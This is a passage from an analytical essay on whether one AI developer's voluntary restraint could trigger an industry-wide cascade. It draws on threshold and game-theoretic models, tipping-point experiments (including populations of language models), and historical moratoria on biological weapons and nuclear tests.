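In three of these cases, all six companies end up with the same limit, but A deserves a different amount of credit in each. Without the accident, A's example sets off the whole cascade. If the accident happens when B has its original threshold, A's example makes no difference, because B would now adopt the limit on its own and the others would follow B. If the accident happens when B is more reluctant, the cascade needs both the accident and A's example. An observer who sees only that A announced first and that five rivals followed cannot tell which of these happened, and A may not know either.

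The timing is a weak clue. The accident makes companies move in clusters instead of one by one, but companies take different amounts of time to write a policy, so B might publish three months after A even if both had decided on the same day. Better evidence would be what B was planning before A moved, or what a developer did if it had seen A's example but had no reason to fear the accident. Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does, and the same warning applies to inferring one company's influence.

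The model can also run backwards if developers are free to drop a limit. Suppose all six have adopted it, with the original thresholds, and A then abandons it. Each of the remaining five now sees only four others, which is too few for F, so F leaves. E then sees three others and leaves as well, and the process continues until nobody is left. If F had left first, nobody would have followed, because the rest need at most four others. If C had left first, F, E and D would have followed, leaving A and B. The effect of a departure therefore depends on which company leaves, and the one that began the cascade can do the most damage.

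### Costs, penalties and critical mass

In 1969 the hockey player Teddy Green suffered a serious head injury from an opponent's stick. Another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one because the others did. If the league required helmets, he said, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), used the story to introduce a general account of choices that depend on what other people do. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling found the same pattern in applause, jaywalking and attendance at faculty seminars. His main result was that one group can have several stable outcomes. Granovetter borrowed the idea of a threshold from Schelling's earlier work on how neighbourhoods become segregated.

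Schelling worked with payoffs, which explain where a threshold comes from. Let k be the number of other developers already restraining themselves. A developer that joins them suffers a competitive loss, c(k), which is the sales, staff and investment it loses to companies still racing, minus anything it gains from being safer. A developer that holds out faces a penalty, s(k), as recruits choose other employers, customers complain and regulators take an interest. A developer joins if s(k) is greater than c(k), and its threshold is the lowest k at which this happens, provided that s(k) remains greater for every higher k.

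Suppose there are six identical developers. The penalty for holding out rises by 3 units with each developer that joins, so s(k) = 3k. The cost of joining starts at 10 and falls by 1 each time, so c(k) = 10 − k. A developer joins when 3k > 10 − k, which means when k is greater than 2.5. When two others have joined, the penalty is 6 and the cost is 8, so it refuses. When three have joined, the penalty is 9 and the cost is 7, so it joins. The tipping point is three adopters. In general, if the penalty rises by a per adopter and the cost starts at b and falls by d per adopter, a developer joins when k is greater than b/(a + d). Doubling the penalty to 6 per adopter lowers this threshold from 2.5 to about 1.4, so two adopters would be enough.

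Each of the three developers that form this critical mass sees only two others restraining themselves, so it gives up 8 to avoid a penalty of 6. Each would do better to leave, until a fourth company joins and makes staying worthwhile. Somebody has to bear that early loss, out of conviction or as a gamble that others will follow, unless the three can agree to move together. Such an agreement needs no enforcement once the fourth has joined. Schelling notes that in such cases it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make the right choice, and that communication alone can create that expectation.

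In other cases no tipping point exists. If restraint initially cost 25 instead of 10, a developer whose five rivals had all restrained themselves would still face a cost of 20, against a penalty of 15 for not joining them. Since c(k) exceeds s(k) at every possible k, a developer would never have enough reason to join, however many others had. Praise for the first adopters would help only if it changed the cost or the penalty.

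A company may also give up more by restraining itself as more of its rivals do the same. Schelling's example is whaling, where every captain who observes a quota leaves more whales for a captain who does not. An AI company whose rivals have all paused could gain a great deal by carrying on alone. If this gain grows faster than the penalty for holding out, each company that joins makes the next one harder to win over. Early successes would then be misleading, because the first few companies would have joined when they had the least to gain by holding out.

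### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all cooperated. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate only if the others will. The game is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Only the stag hunt has a tipping point, and the players may never reach it.

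Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this distinction to AI companies while all three worked at OpenAI. They consider two companies that can each develop responsibly or cut corners. Suppose that each gets 4 if both are responsible and 2 if neither is, and that a company gets nothing if it is responsible alone. The type of game then depends on the reward for cutting corners while the other company is responsible. If this reward is 3, the game is a stag hunt. A company that thinks its rival will be responsible with probability p expects 4p from being responsible and 3p + 2(1 − p) from cutting corners, so it should be responsible if p is above two thirds. If the reward is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a company does better by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will be responsible. A penalty of 2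 for cutting corners while the rival is responsible would lower that reward to 3 and make the game a stag hunt.

In this model, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if both cooperate, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and fare worse if both cut corners. These five factors interact. A company that shows it can be trusted makes its rival more willing to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to trust the rival. Distrust can build in the same way. A developer can influence its rivals' trust directly by being open about its intentions and conduct. It has less control over the gains and losses, many of which depend on customers, courts and governments.

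Askell and her co-authors think one-off games make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against betrayal. But they acknowledge that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game. If one model could give its owner a decisive advantage, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter betrayal. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit that it may not, because companies that enter a market late can often copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes.

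The small number of frontier developers has mixed effects, one of which is that trust is easier when there are fewer companies to worry about. Suppose the payoffs above depend on every other company cooperating, and each does so with an independent probability of 90%. In a group of three, the chance that both others cooperate is 81%, which is above the two-thirds threshold. In a group of six, the chance that all five others cooperate falls to 59%, so a cautious company would not cooperate.

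However, social pressure may require more companies than the industry has. In the earlier example, the penalty exceeded the cost once three others had joined, but a company in an industry of three has only two others. Schelling describes the many-player prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt with too few people to reach the tipping point. This problem disappears if the penalty depends on the share of companies that have joined instead of the number, as in Finnemore and Sikkink's rule that norms tip at about a third of states. Journalists may well treat two companies out of three as "the industry", but a nervous investor or a large customer may not care what share has joined as long as one good alternative remains.

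### One capable holdout

It matters which developers hold out, as well as how many. If one of the six developers in the earlier example will never join, but is a minor company, the other five can still reach the tipping point of three. If it is as capable as the best of them, customers and researchers who are impatient with the limit can go to it instead, so the others lose more by keeping to the limit. The limit may also fail to prevent the accident it was meant to prevent, in which case the others gain less safety from it.

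If the holdout adds 4 units to everyone's cost, then c(k) = 14 − k, and each of the five willing developers will join only after the other four have. If it adds 7, then c(k) = 17 − k. Even after the other four had joined, a willing developer's cost would be 13, more than the penalty of 12 it would avoid by joining. There is no longer a tipping point, although five of the six companies have the same preferences as before. For those five, the holdout is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state.

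Schelling makes a similar point about whalers. If enough people hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by restraining itself, so the number who stay outside the agreement matters. A lighthouse depends only on how many people contribute, since the light is just as useful to those who paid for it when others use it for free. Some AI safety measures resemble the lighthouse, in that a developer that protects its own users from a harmful product benefits whatever its rivals do. A limit on dangerous capabilities resembles the whaling quota, and one careless company could defeat it.

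*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) examines when one actor's precautions encourage or discourage those of others. Its main example is airline baggage. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had put the bag containing the bomb on a plane in Malta, and staff at Frankfurt and London loaded it onto later flights without inspecting it because they assumed that staff in Malta had done so. An airline gains less from inspecting its own bags when uninspected ones keep arriving from elsewhere.

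In the simplest version of the model, precautions are worth at most p(L − q) to an airline, where p is the chance that its own carelessness leads to a disaster, L is what that disaster would cost it, and q is the loss it expects from other airlines' carelessness. Suppose that p is 10% and L is 1,000. If the others take no precautions and q is 400, the airline will pay up to 60 for its own. If all the others take precautions, q is zero and it will pay up to 100. At a price of 80, either every airline takes precautions or none does, and a few that change their minds can tip the rest. A developer that expects a rival to cause a catastrophe anyway has the same reason to doubt the value of its own precautions.

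Vaccination, by contrast, gives the next person less reason to get vaccinated, because the disease becomes rare once enough people have had the vaccine. Research can have the same effect, because a company may be able to learn from a competitor's discoveries without paying for its own. Heal and Kunreuther show that neither case can tip. This matters for Amodei's hope that rivals will adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques. Publication may spread the techniques quickly while giving other companies less reason to pay for safety research themselves.

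For cases that can tip, Heal and Kunreuther define a minimum critical coalition as the smallest group whose change of behaviour will lead everyone else to change too. They prove that, of all the groups that could have this effect, it is also the cheapest to persuade. A campaigner with a limited budget should therefore look for the few companies whose carelessness most discourages the others, which may not be the ones most willing to listen.

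### Models of AI races

The models so far treat restraint as a choice between two options and leave out the race between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of competition to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much each team minds losing, and at 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

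In the model, more teams generally mean more danger. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and the teams' capabilities vary over the same range as their safety levels. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows all the capabilities, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When capabilities are known, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, so a leader that is almost tied takes almost no precautions. These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The model also assumes one finishing line and one winner, whereas AI companies have so far kept overtaking each other.

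*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that a comfortable lead favours restraint, this time between two countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence. The leading country will join a moratorium that its rival observes if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. The threshold depends on the leader's chance of losing the race, how much it would mind losing, and how much racing alone would improve its odds. In a hypothetical example, safe victory is worth 1, defeat by a safe rival is worth 0, racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe for the winner, and the advantage from racing alone (the paper's B) is 1. A leader with a 50% chance of losing then joins if the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is at least 2.2 times the value of winning. With a 20% chance of losing, the threshold is 0.3 times. A company far ahead can thus accept a limit that would be unattractive in a close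 race, which supports Amodei's view that leaders are better placed to start a race to the top. Askell and her co-authors likewise expect close competition to make cooperation harder.

Formal promises can help in some races. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated 100 players who compete in pairs and copy whichever strategies pay best. Players who skip safety precautions advance faster, but if they win they may suffer a setback that destroys their gains. When skipping precautions makes a player one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. If the risk is above about 78%, players take precautions without any help. If it is below 33%, the group does better by skipping them. In between, everyone would gain if all players took precautions, but competition drives them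 to skip precautions.

Han and colleagues then let players promise each other to be safe before starting. In much of the middle zone, the most successful players made the promise, kept it only with partners who had also made it, and punished those who broke it. A player who refused to promise therefore could not take advantage of a cautious partner. Punishment slowed the offender's development and could also slow the punisher's. Unsafe behaviour fell further when punishing slowed the punisher only slightly. When it slowed both equally, some players made the promise in order to cheat. An outside institution that did the punishing produced similar benefits without slowing the honest players.

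Players in the model make binding agreements and can see when a partner breaks one, whereas an AI company can usually rewrite its own safety policy and has no obvious lawful way to slow down a rival that breaks a promise. Han and colleagues suggest damage to the offender's reputation as one possible punishment and legal contracts as a way to enforce agreements. Their results support conditional commitments with enforcement more strongly than they support a unilateral promise made in the hope that rivals will copy it.

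All these models assume that players respond to each other's conduct, and people in an experiment did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a similar race. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising it from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, so the findings are tentative, and participants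 in an online game have much less at stake than a company's board. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies. In any single round the unsafe choice still brings the greater reward, and it harms a player only through the risk that has built up by the end.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in response to Amodei's call to pace the frontier, presents the economic model closest to the events of autumn 2026. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms in the model care only about those profits, and any concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier to sustain.

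Suppose two firms are level with each other, and their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Pacing then gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so it is at least as attractive as racing if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to about 10% a year. But each firm also has to consider what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels both are stable, and what the firms do depends on what each expects of the other. One company's example is most likely to matter in this middle range, because rivals would ignore it if the danger were lower and would have enough reason to slow down without it if the danger were higher.

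In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance past the safety threshold, then waits until either its rival or safety research catches up. A rival that speeds up while the leader pauses may therefore still accept restraint, provided it stops when it draws level. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but both firms could still race even if research is very fast.

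Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest models until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The results differ because the players can do different things with the information. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a competitor is close can only lead it to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firms watch each other continuously, and if one stops holding back, its rival does too. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when companies can respond to what they see, and it could do harm if it revealed a close race without also revealing who was being careful.

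### Conditions for a cascade among AI developers

Judging from the models and the history of norms among states, six conditions would make a cascade of restraint among frontier developers likely. Not all of them are essential. No cascade can happen unless joining becomes worthwhile, but a norm could spread without a standing body behind it, as women's suffrage did.

1. *Others can check the restraint.* A published promise is not enough, because an outsider has to be able to find out whether the company kept it. Independent checking is uncommon even in safety research. In a small pilot study, Navaie looked for an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of the central claim in ten papers on alignment and found none.

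2. *Joining gets easier as others join.* The penalty for holding out has to catch up with the competitive cost before the supply of developers runs out. Evidence for this would be a late adopter that faced more pressure than the early ones, or lost less business. If each new adopter instead makes holding out more profitable, the first few successes say little about the rest.

3. *The critical actors join.* These are the developers that could take over the business their rivals gave up, or whose models could cause the feared harm on their own. Which companies they are depends on the limit. A rule about one dangerous capability has to cover only the companies that have it or soon will.

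4. *Someone penalises holdouts.* The penalty may come from employees, customers, investors, governments or other developers, but it has to be large compared with what the holdout gains. It also has to be cheap for whoever imposes it, or they will leave the job to others.

5. *A standing body carries the norm.* Such a body can keep records, compare companies by the same standard and punish breaches without falling behind in the race itself. It can also preserve a commitment when a company's leaders change. The threshold models do not need one, so this condition rests more on the experience of treaties and on the simulations in which an institution did the punishing.

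6. *The first mover keeps its own promise.* Companies that joined because of its example may leave if it withdraws, and those still deciding will trust the next promise less. The hardest test comes early, when few others have joined and the first mover is still paying more for its restraint than it would lose by giving it up.

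## Laboratory experiments on tipping

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs for each choice, pay participants accordingly and repeat the same situation many times, whereas nobody can measure what a particular AI company would lose by joining a limit. These experiments confirm that tipping points exist. The best-known result is that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a group's convention, which seems encouraging for an industry where one or two companies want to change the rules.

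### Changing a name

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each partner typed a name for the person. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only their partner's answer, and did not know who the partner was or how many others were playing. Every group soon settled on a single name.

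Each group also contained people working for the researchers. Once the group had a convention, they all began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", and never stopped. In five of the groups, they made up less than 25% of the members, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name. In the other five groups, minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary members, and a minority of 31% won over all of them. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

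Ten groups is a small sample. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point under these conditions probably lay between the two. Centola and colleagues also give a more exact figure of about 24%, which comes from a computer model.

### Why a quarter was enough

In the model, people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 encounters. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of people's choices in the experiment. If a quarter of a large group always says "Mary", a typical person hears it in three of 12 encounters. But the pairings are random, so at any moment about 1.4% of people have heard it in seven or more. They start saying "Mary" too, which makes it more common and wins over others. If the minority is only 15%, about 0.07% of people hear the new name that often, and they usually return to the old one before anybody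 joins them.

A minority can win because people judge the whole group from a small sample, which is sometimes misleading. A longer memory gives them a better sample and makes the convention harder to overturn. In Centola and colleagues' model, the tipping point was a little above 10% when people remembered four encounters and 40% when they remembered 100. It fell below 10% if people liked the new name twice as much as the old one. They warned that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value".

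Each AI developer can list its rivals and read their published policies, even if it cannot check whether the rivals follow them, so it does not have to guess from a sample. A player who knew everyone's choice and cared only about matching would not switch until at least half of the others had.

Other research also gives varying estimates of the minority share needed for tipping. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes 20% to 30% as typical, though the figure depends on how people are connected and how they think. Studies of women in corporate leadership have suggested 30% to 40%, while minorities as small as 0.3% seem to have set off some changes in language.

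### Norms that outlive their usefulness

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied how groups can fail to drop a norm that has become harmful. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Students' preferences then switched at random times, until everyone would have earned more from green. If two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of group members who had chosen the other colour, so the first people to abandon blue paid the most.

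Let b be the extra money a person earns from their preferred colour, and p the maximum penalty. The tipping threshold, as a share of the group, is 0.5 − 0.5(b/p). If b is zero, people follow the majority and the threshold is 50%. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. By changing b and p, the researchers created groups with thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%.

Someone still has to switch first, and in the model a person will do so if (1 + γ)(b/p) is at least 1, where γ (gamma) is the number of rounds by which they expect their own switch to bring the change forward. This requires a γ of at least 1.5 rounds when the threshold is 30%, and at least about six when it is 43%. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. By those estimates, more than half the students would go first at the 30% threshold, but only about one in a hundred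 would at 43%.

The results fitted this pattern. Green took over in all six groups with a threshold of 30% and in five of the six with a threshold of 23%, but in none of the six with a threshold of 43%. According to VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, the share choosing green in the 43% groups never rose above 20%, although eventually nearly everyone would have preferred green.

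Six more groups could set the penalties themselves. They could have made experimenting cheap, but chose penalties that put the average threshold at 40%, and only one group changed. At first, students who still preferred blue set high penalties. Later, students who preferred green did the same, to avoid losses during a confused transition. People who had just lost a lot of money to a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty for others. Pressure to conform can therefore protect a norm that hardly anybody wants, which is a reason not to assume that social pressure among AI companies will favour caution.

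The researchers also tried to help groups whose threshold was 43%:

| Change to the experiment | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences in round 14 | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for people who chose the winning colour longest | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about everyone's choices | 1 of 6 |

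(These are the working paper's figures. VoxEU gives ten successes out of 12, not nine, for the poll and the public information together.)

The poll and the public information worked best. Neither changed anyone's costs, but people learned from them that others wanted to change too. A poll of AI developers would probably achieve less, because a company might endorse a limit hoping that only its rivals would keep to it. The students had no such reason to lie, since nobody gained by being the only one to choose blue.

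Instant information may have failed because the first movers quickly saw that nobody had followed them, and people made fewer attempts than in the groups without it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other doing so. The experiment suggests that the same visibility could discourage the first company if it sees five rivals carrying on as before.

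Even in groups that changed, most of the people who started the change earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. The rewards led some people in every group to start a change, but half of these groups still failed to change, perhaps because the rewards had no effect on the slightly more reluctant people whose support the instigators needed.

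### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with copies of a language model instead of people. Their results show how AI models behave, not how the companies that make them do.

Each population contained 24 copies of the same model, or 48 in one case. Two copies at a time chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy received a record of its last few encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. The populations still settled on a shared letter, usually M. Individual copies had shown no significant preference before they began to interact, yet two of the four models ended on M in all 40 runs.

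The researchers then started populations with complete agreement on one letter and added copies that always chose the other. The table shows how many of these committed copies it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
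| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the letter Q without any committed copies, while populations of Llama 2 gave up the letter M only when committed copies made up two thirds of the population. The game was almost the same each time, so the critical mass depended heavily on which model was playing and which letter it had to give up.

Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how models behave in a standard experiment, and that populations developed preferences their members had lacked. Memorisation also seems a poor explanation for the results in the table, since populations of models copying the published human experiments should have tipped at about 25%. All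 four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Ashery and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

### When restraint is costly

In the naming game, "Mary" was as good a name as any other, so players lost nothing by saying it. In the colour game, the new norm eventually paid everyone more. But an AI company that delays a model may lose money even if all its rivals delay theirs too. In the formula from the colour game, such a loss makes b negative and pushes the tipping threshold above 50%. If the delay costs a company 30% of the maximum penalty for standing apart, the threshold is 65%. If it costs more than the whole penalty, there is no tipping point.

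*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model of norms that are costly to adopt. In the model, the same campaign can tip a population, achieve little or provoke a backlash, depending on the cost and on how people feel about inequality. Tipping is easier if many people dislike being better off than others, and harder if many care only about themselves or dislike being worse off. It is probably harder among companies in a race, because they worry much more about falling behind than about getting ahead.

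The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han put people in a situation more like that of AI developers, because the unsafe choice earned more in every round, whatever the opponent did. The winner's prize was 100 points, but a setback wiped out all of a player's earnings. When the maximum risk of a setback was 60%, two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 27. Players still chose the unsafe option 56% of the time after the first round, compared with 64% when the maximum risk was 10%.

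Unconditional restraint did particularly badly in the game. If one player is always safe and the other makes one unsafe choice and is safe from then on, the second player wins by half a step. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, that unsafe choice adds a risk of less than 7%. In the researchers' model, always being safe was never a stable strategy. At the highest level of risk, the stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent, which resembles a conditional commitment. This result depends on the winner taking the whole prize however small the lead, and the AI industry has not worked that way so far.

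The evidence that players copied each other is also weaker than it first appears. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about a third instead of nearly doubling them, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Each game had only two players, so the experiment could not identify a critical mass. It also left out the possibility that one company's accident harms everyone, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

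### What 25% means in a group of six

Among six developers, one committed company is 17% of the group and two are 33%, so no committed minority can fall in the range around 25% where Centola's groups tipped. In a group of four, a single company is already 25%. If that threshold applied there, any developer could convert the other three by staying committed. But if one company were committed to restraint and another to racing, both would meet the threshold and they could not both succeed, so the threshold cannot hold in a group of four.

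The formula from the colour game gives a better idea of how much the answer could vary. A developer with five rivals would need two of them to move first if the threshold were 23% or 30%, three if it were 43%, and four if it were 65%. Nobody knows which of these thresholds, if any, applies to AI developers.

At a threshold of 43%, half of the smaller groups in the colour game changed and none of the larger ones did, presumably because each person's choice had more effect in a smaller group. But the smaller groups had the lowest average earnings of any condition, because their transitions took so long. Companies that adopted a limit early would suffer similar losses if their industry took years to agree on it.

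Losing one committed member also matters more in a small group. If eight of 24 people are committed and one drops out, the minority falls from 33% to 29%, which is still above Centola's tipping point. If two of six companies are committed and one drops out, it falls from 33% to 17%, which is below it. Centola's committed minority could not lose members because they worked for the researchers and had nothing at stake, but a company can change its mind.

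It also matters which companies commit. idw's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026), a research press release, describes simulations on real social networks. Campaigns did best when they considered people's connections as well as their thresholds. If the most reluctant people were hard to move, the best targets were those connected to many others already close to changing. Six developers that all watch each other differ less in their connections, so a campaigner would learn more from finding out which rivals are nearly persuaded than from counting how many have already joined.

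## States that gave up weapons or tests first

Governments have risked more than the few dollars at stake in these experiments. Leading states have halted biological weapons programs, nuclear tests and anti-satellite tests before their rivals agreed to do the same.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) calls the decision highly unusual and unanticipated. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

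The United States lost little by the decision. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials argued that biological weapons had little military use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that this argument was partly a bluff. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners may have feared that poorer countries would build them as a cheap counter to nuclear weapons. If so, the United States stood to gain from a norm against biological weapons.

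Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it came into force in March 1975, and more than 180 states now belong to it.

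At the end of 1971, about four months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 sites, including at least seven factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Without inspections, Western governments had suspicions but little proof until October 1989, when the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain. American and British officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but talks on access to the military laboratories failed in 1996, and the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

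It is hard to establish why the Soviet Union did the opposite of the United States, because Russia keeps the records secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision from interviews, memoirs and studies of Soviet military planning. One faction in the defence ministry thought biological weapons unnecessary because the country had so many nuclear ones, and Nixon's announcement may have strengthened its case. The programme's supporters included Yefim Smirnov, a general with long experience of it, and a prominent biochemist who had influence with Leonid Brezhnev and could promise new weapons from genetic engineering. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably also told the doubters that the Americans had lied and merely moved their work into companies and universities.

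The FBI and the US Army had made this story easier to believe by feeding the Soviet Union false information about weapons research since 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent reported that a secret American programme continued. The White House learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in a joint history that the deception may have greatly expanded Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both conclusions could be right, since the deception might have enlarged one part of a programme that would have existed anyway.

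The convention changed what Soviet leaders could admit. They classified the programme even more strictly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this secrecy and Gorbachev's denials are evidence that a norm existed, but the work continued for 20 years despite it. An AI company that announces a pause may meet the same disbelief. Employees of a rival who want to continue their own work have a motive to call the pause a sham, and their leaders may be unable to check.

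### Nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped, as talks on a treaty began in Geneva.

No treaty or inspections supported this pause. France, which had no part in it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after preparing in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off 178 explosions, more than in any other year. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, treats the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. President John F. Kennedy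 was harsher, saying in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 Soviet scientists let American colleagues install seismometers near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration refused. It argued that the Soviet Union had completed its important tests beforehand, and that the United States needed tests to modernise its weapons and keep them reliable and could not adequately verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly 19 months in which the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

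In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium, for a year. France stopped testing in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a halt that October. Britain, which tested its bombs in Nevada, had to stop too. The American law prohibited tests after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. The end of the cold war probably explains more of the difference from 1985 than Gorbachev's example does, since it had removed much of the reason for new weapons.

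Some countries also gave up less than others by halting tests. The United States had conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), while China had conducted only a few dozen. China kept testing while the others paused, and France resumed in September 1995. After protests around the world, France ended its series in January 1996 with six of its eight planned tests completed. China tested for the last time in July 1996, six weeks before the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

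The treaty has not come into force because 44 named states must all ratify it. The US Senate rejected ratification by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Support keeps growing elsewhere. The treaty had 188 signatures by October 2026, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported the 179th ratification in September. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* records that North Korea tested most recently, in September 2017.

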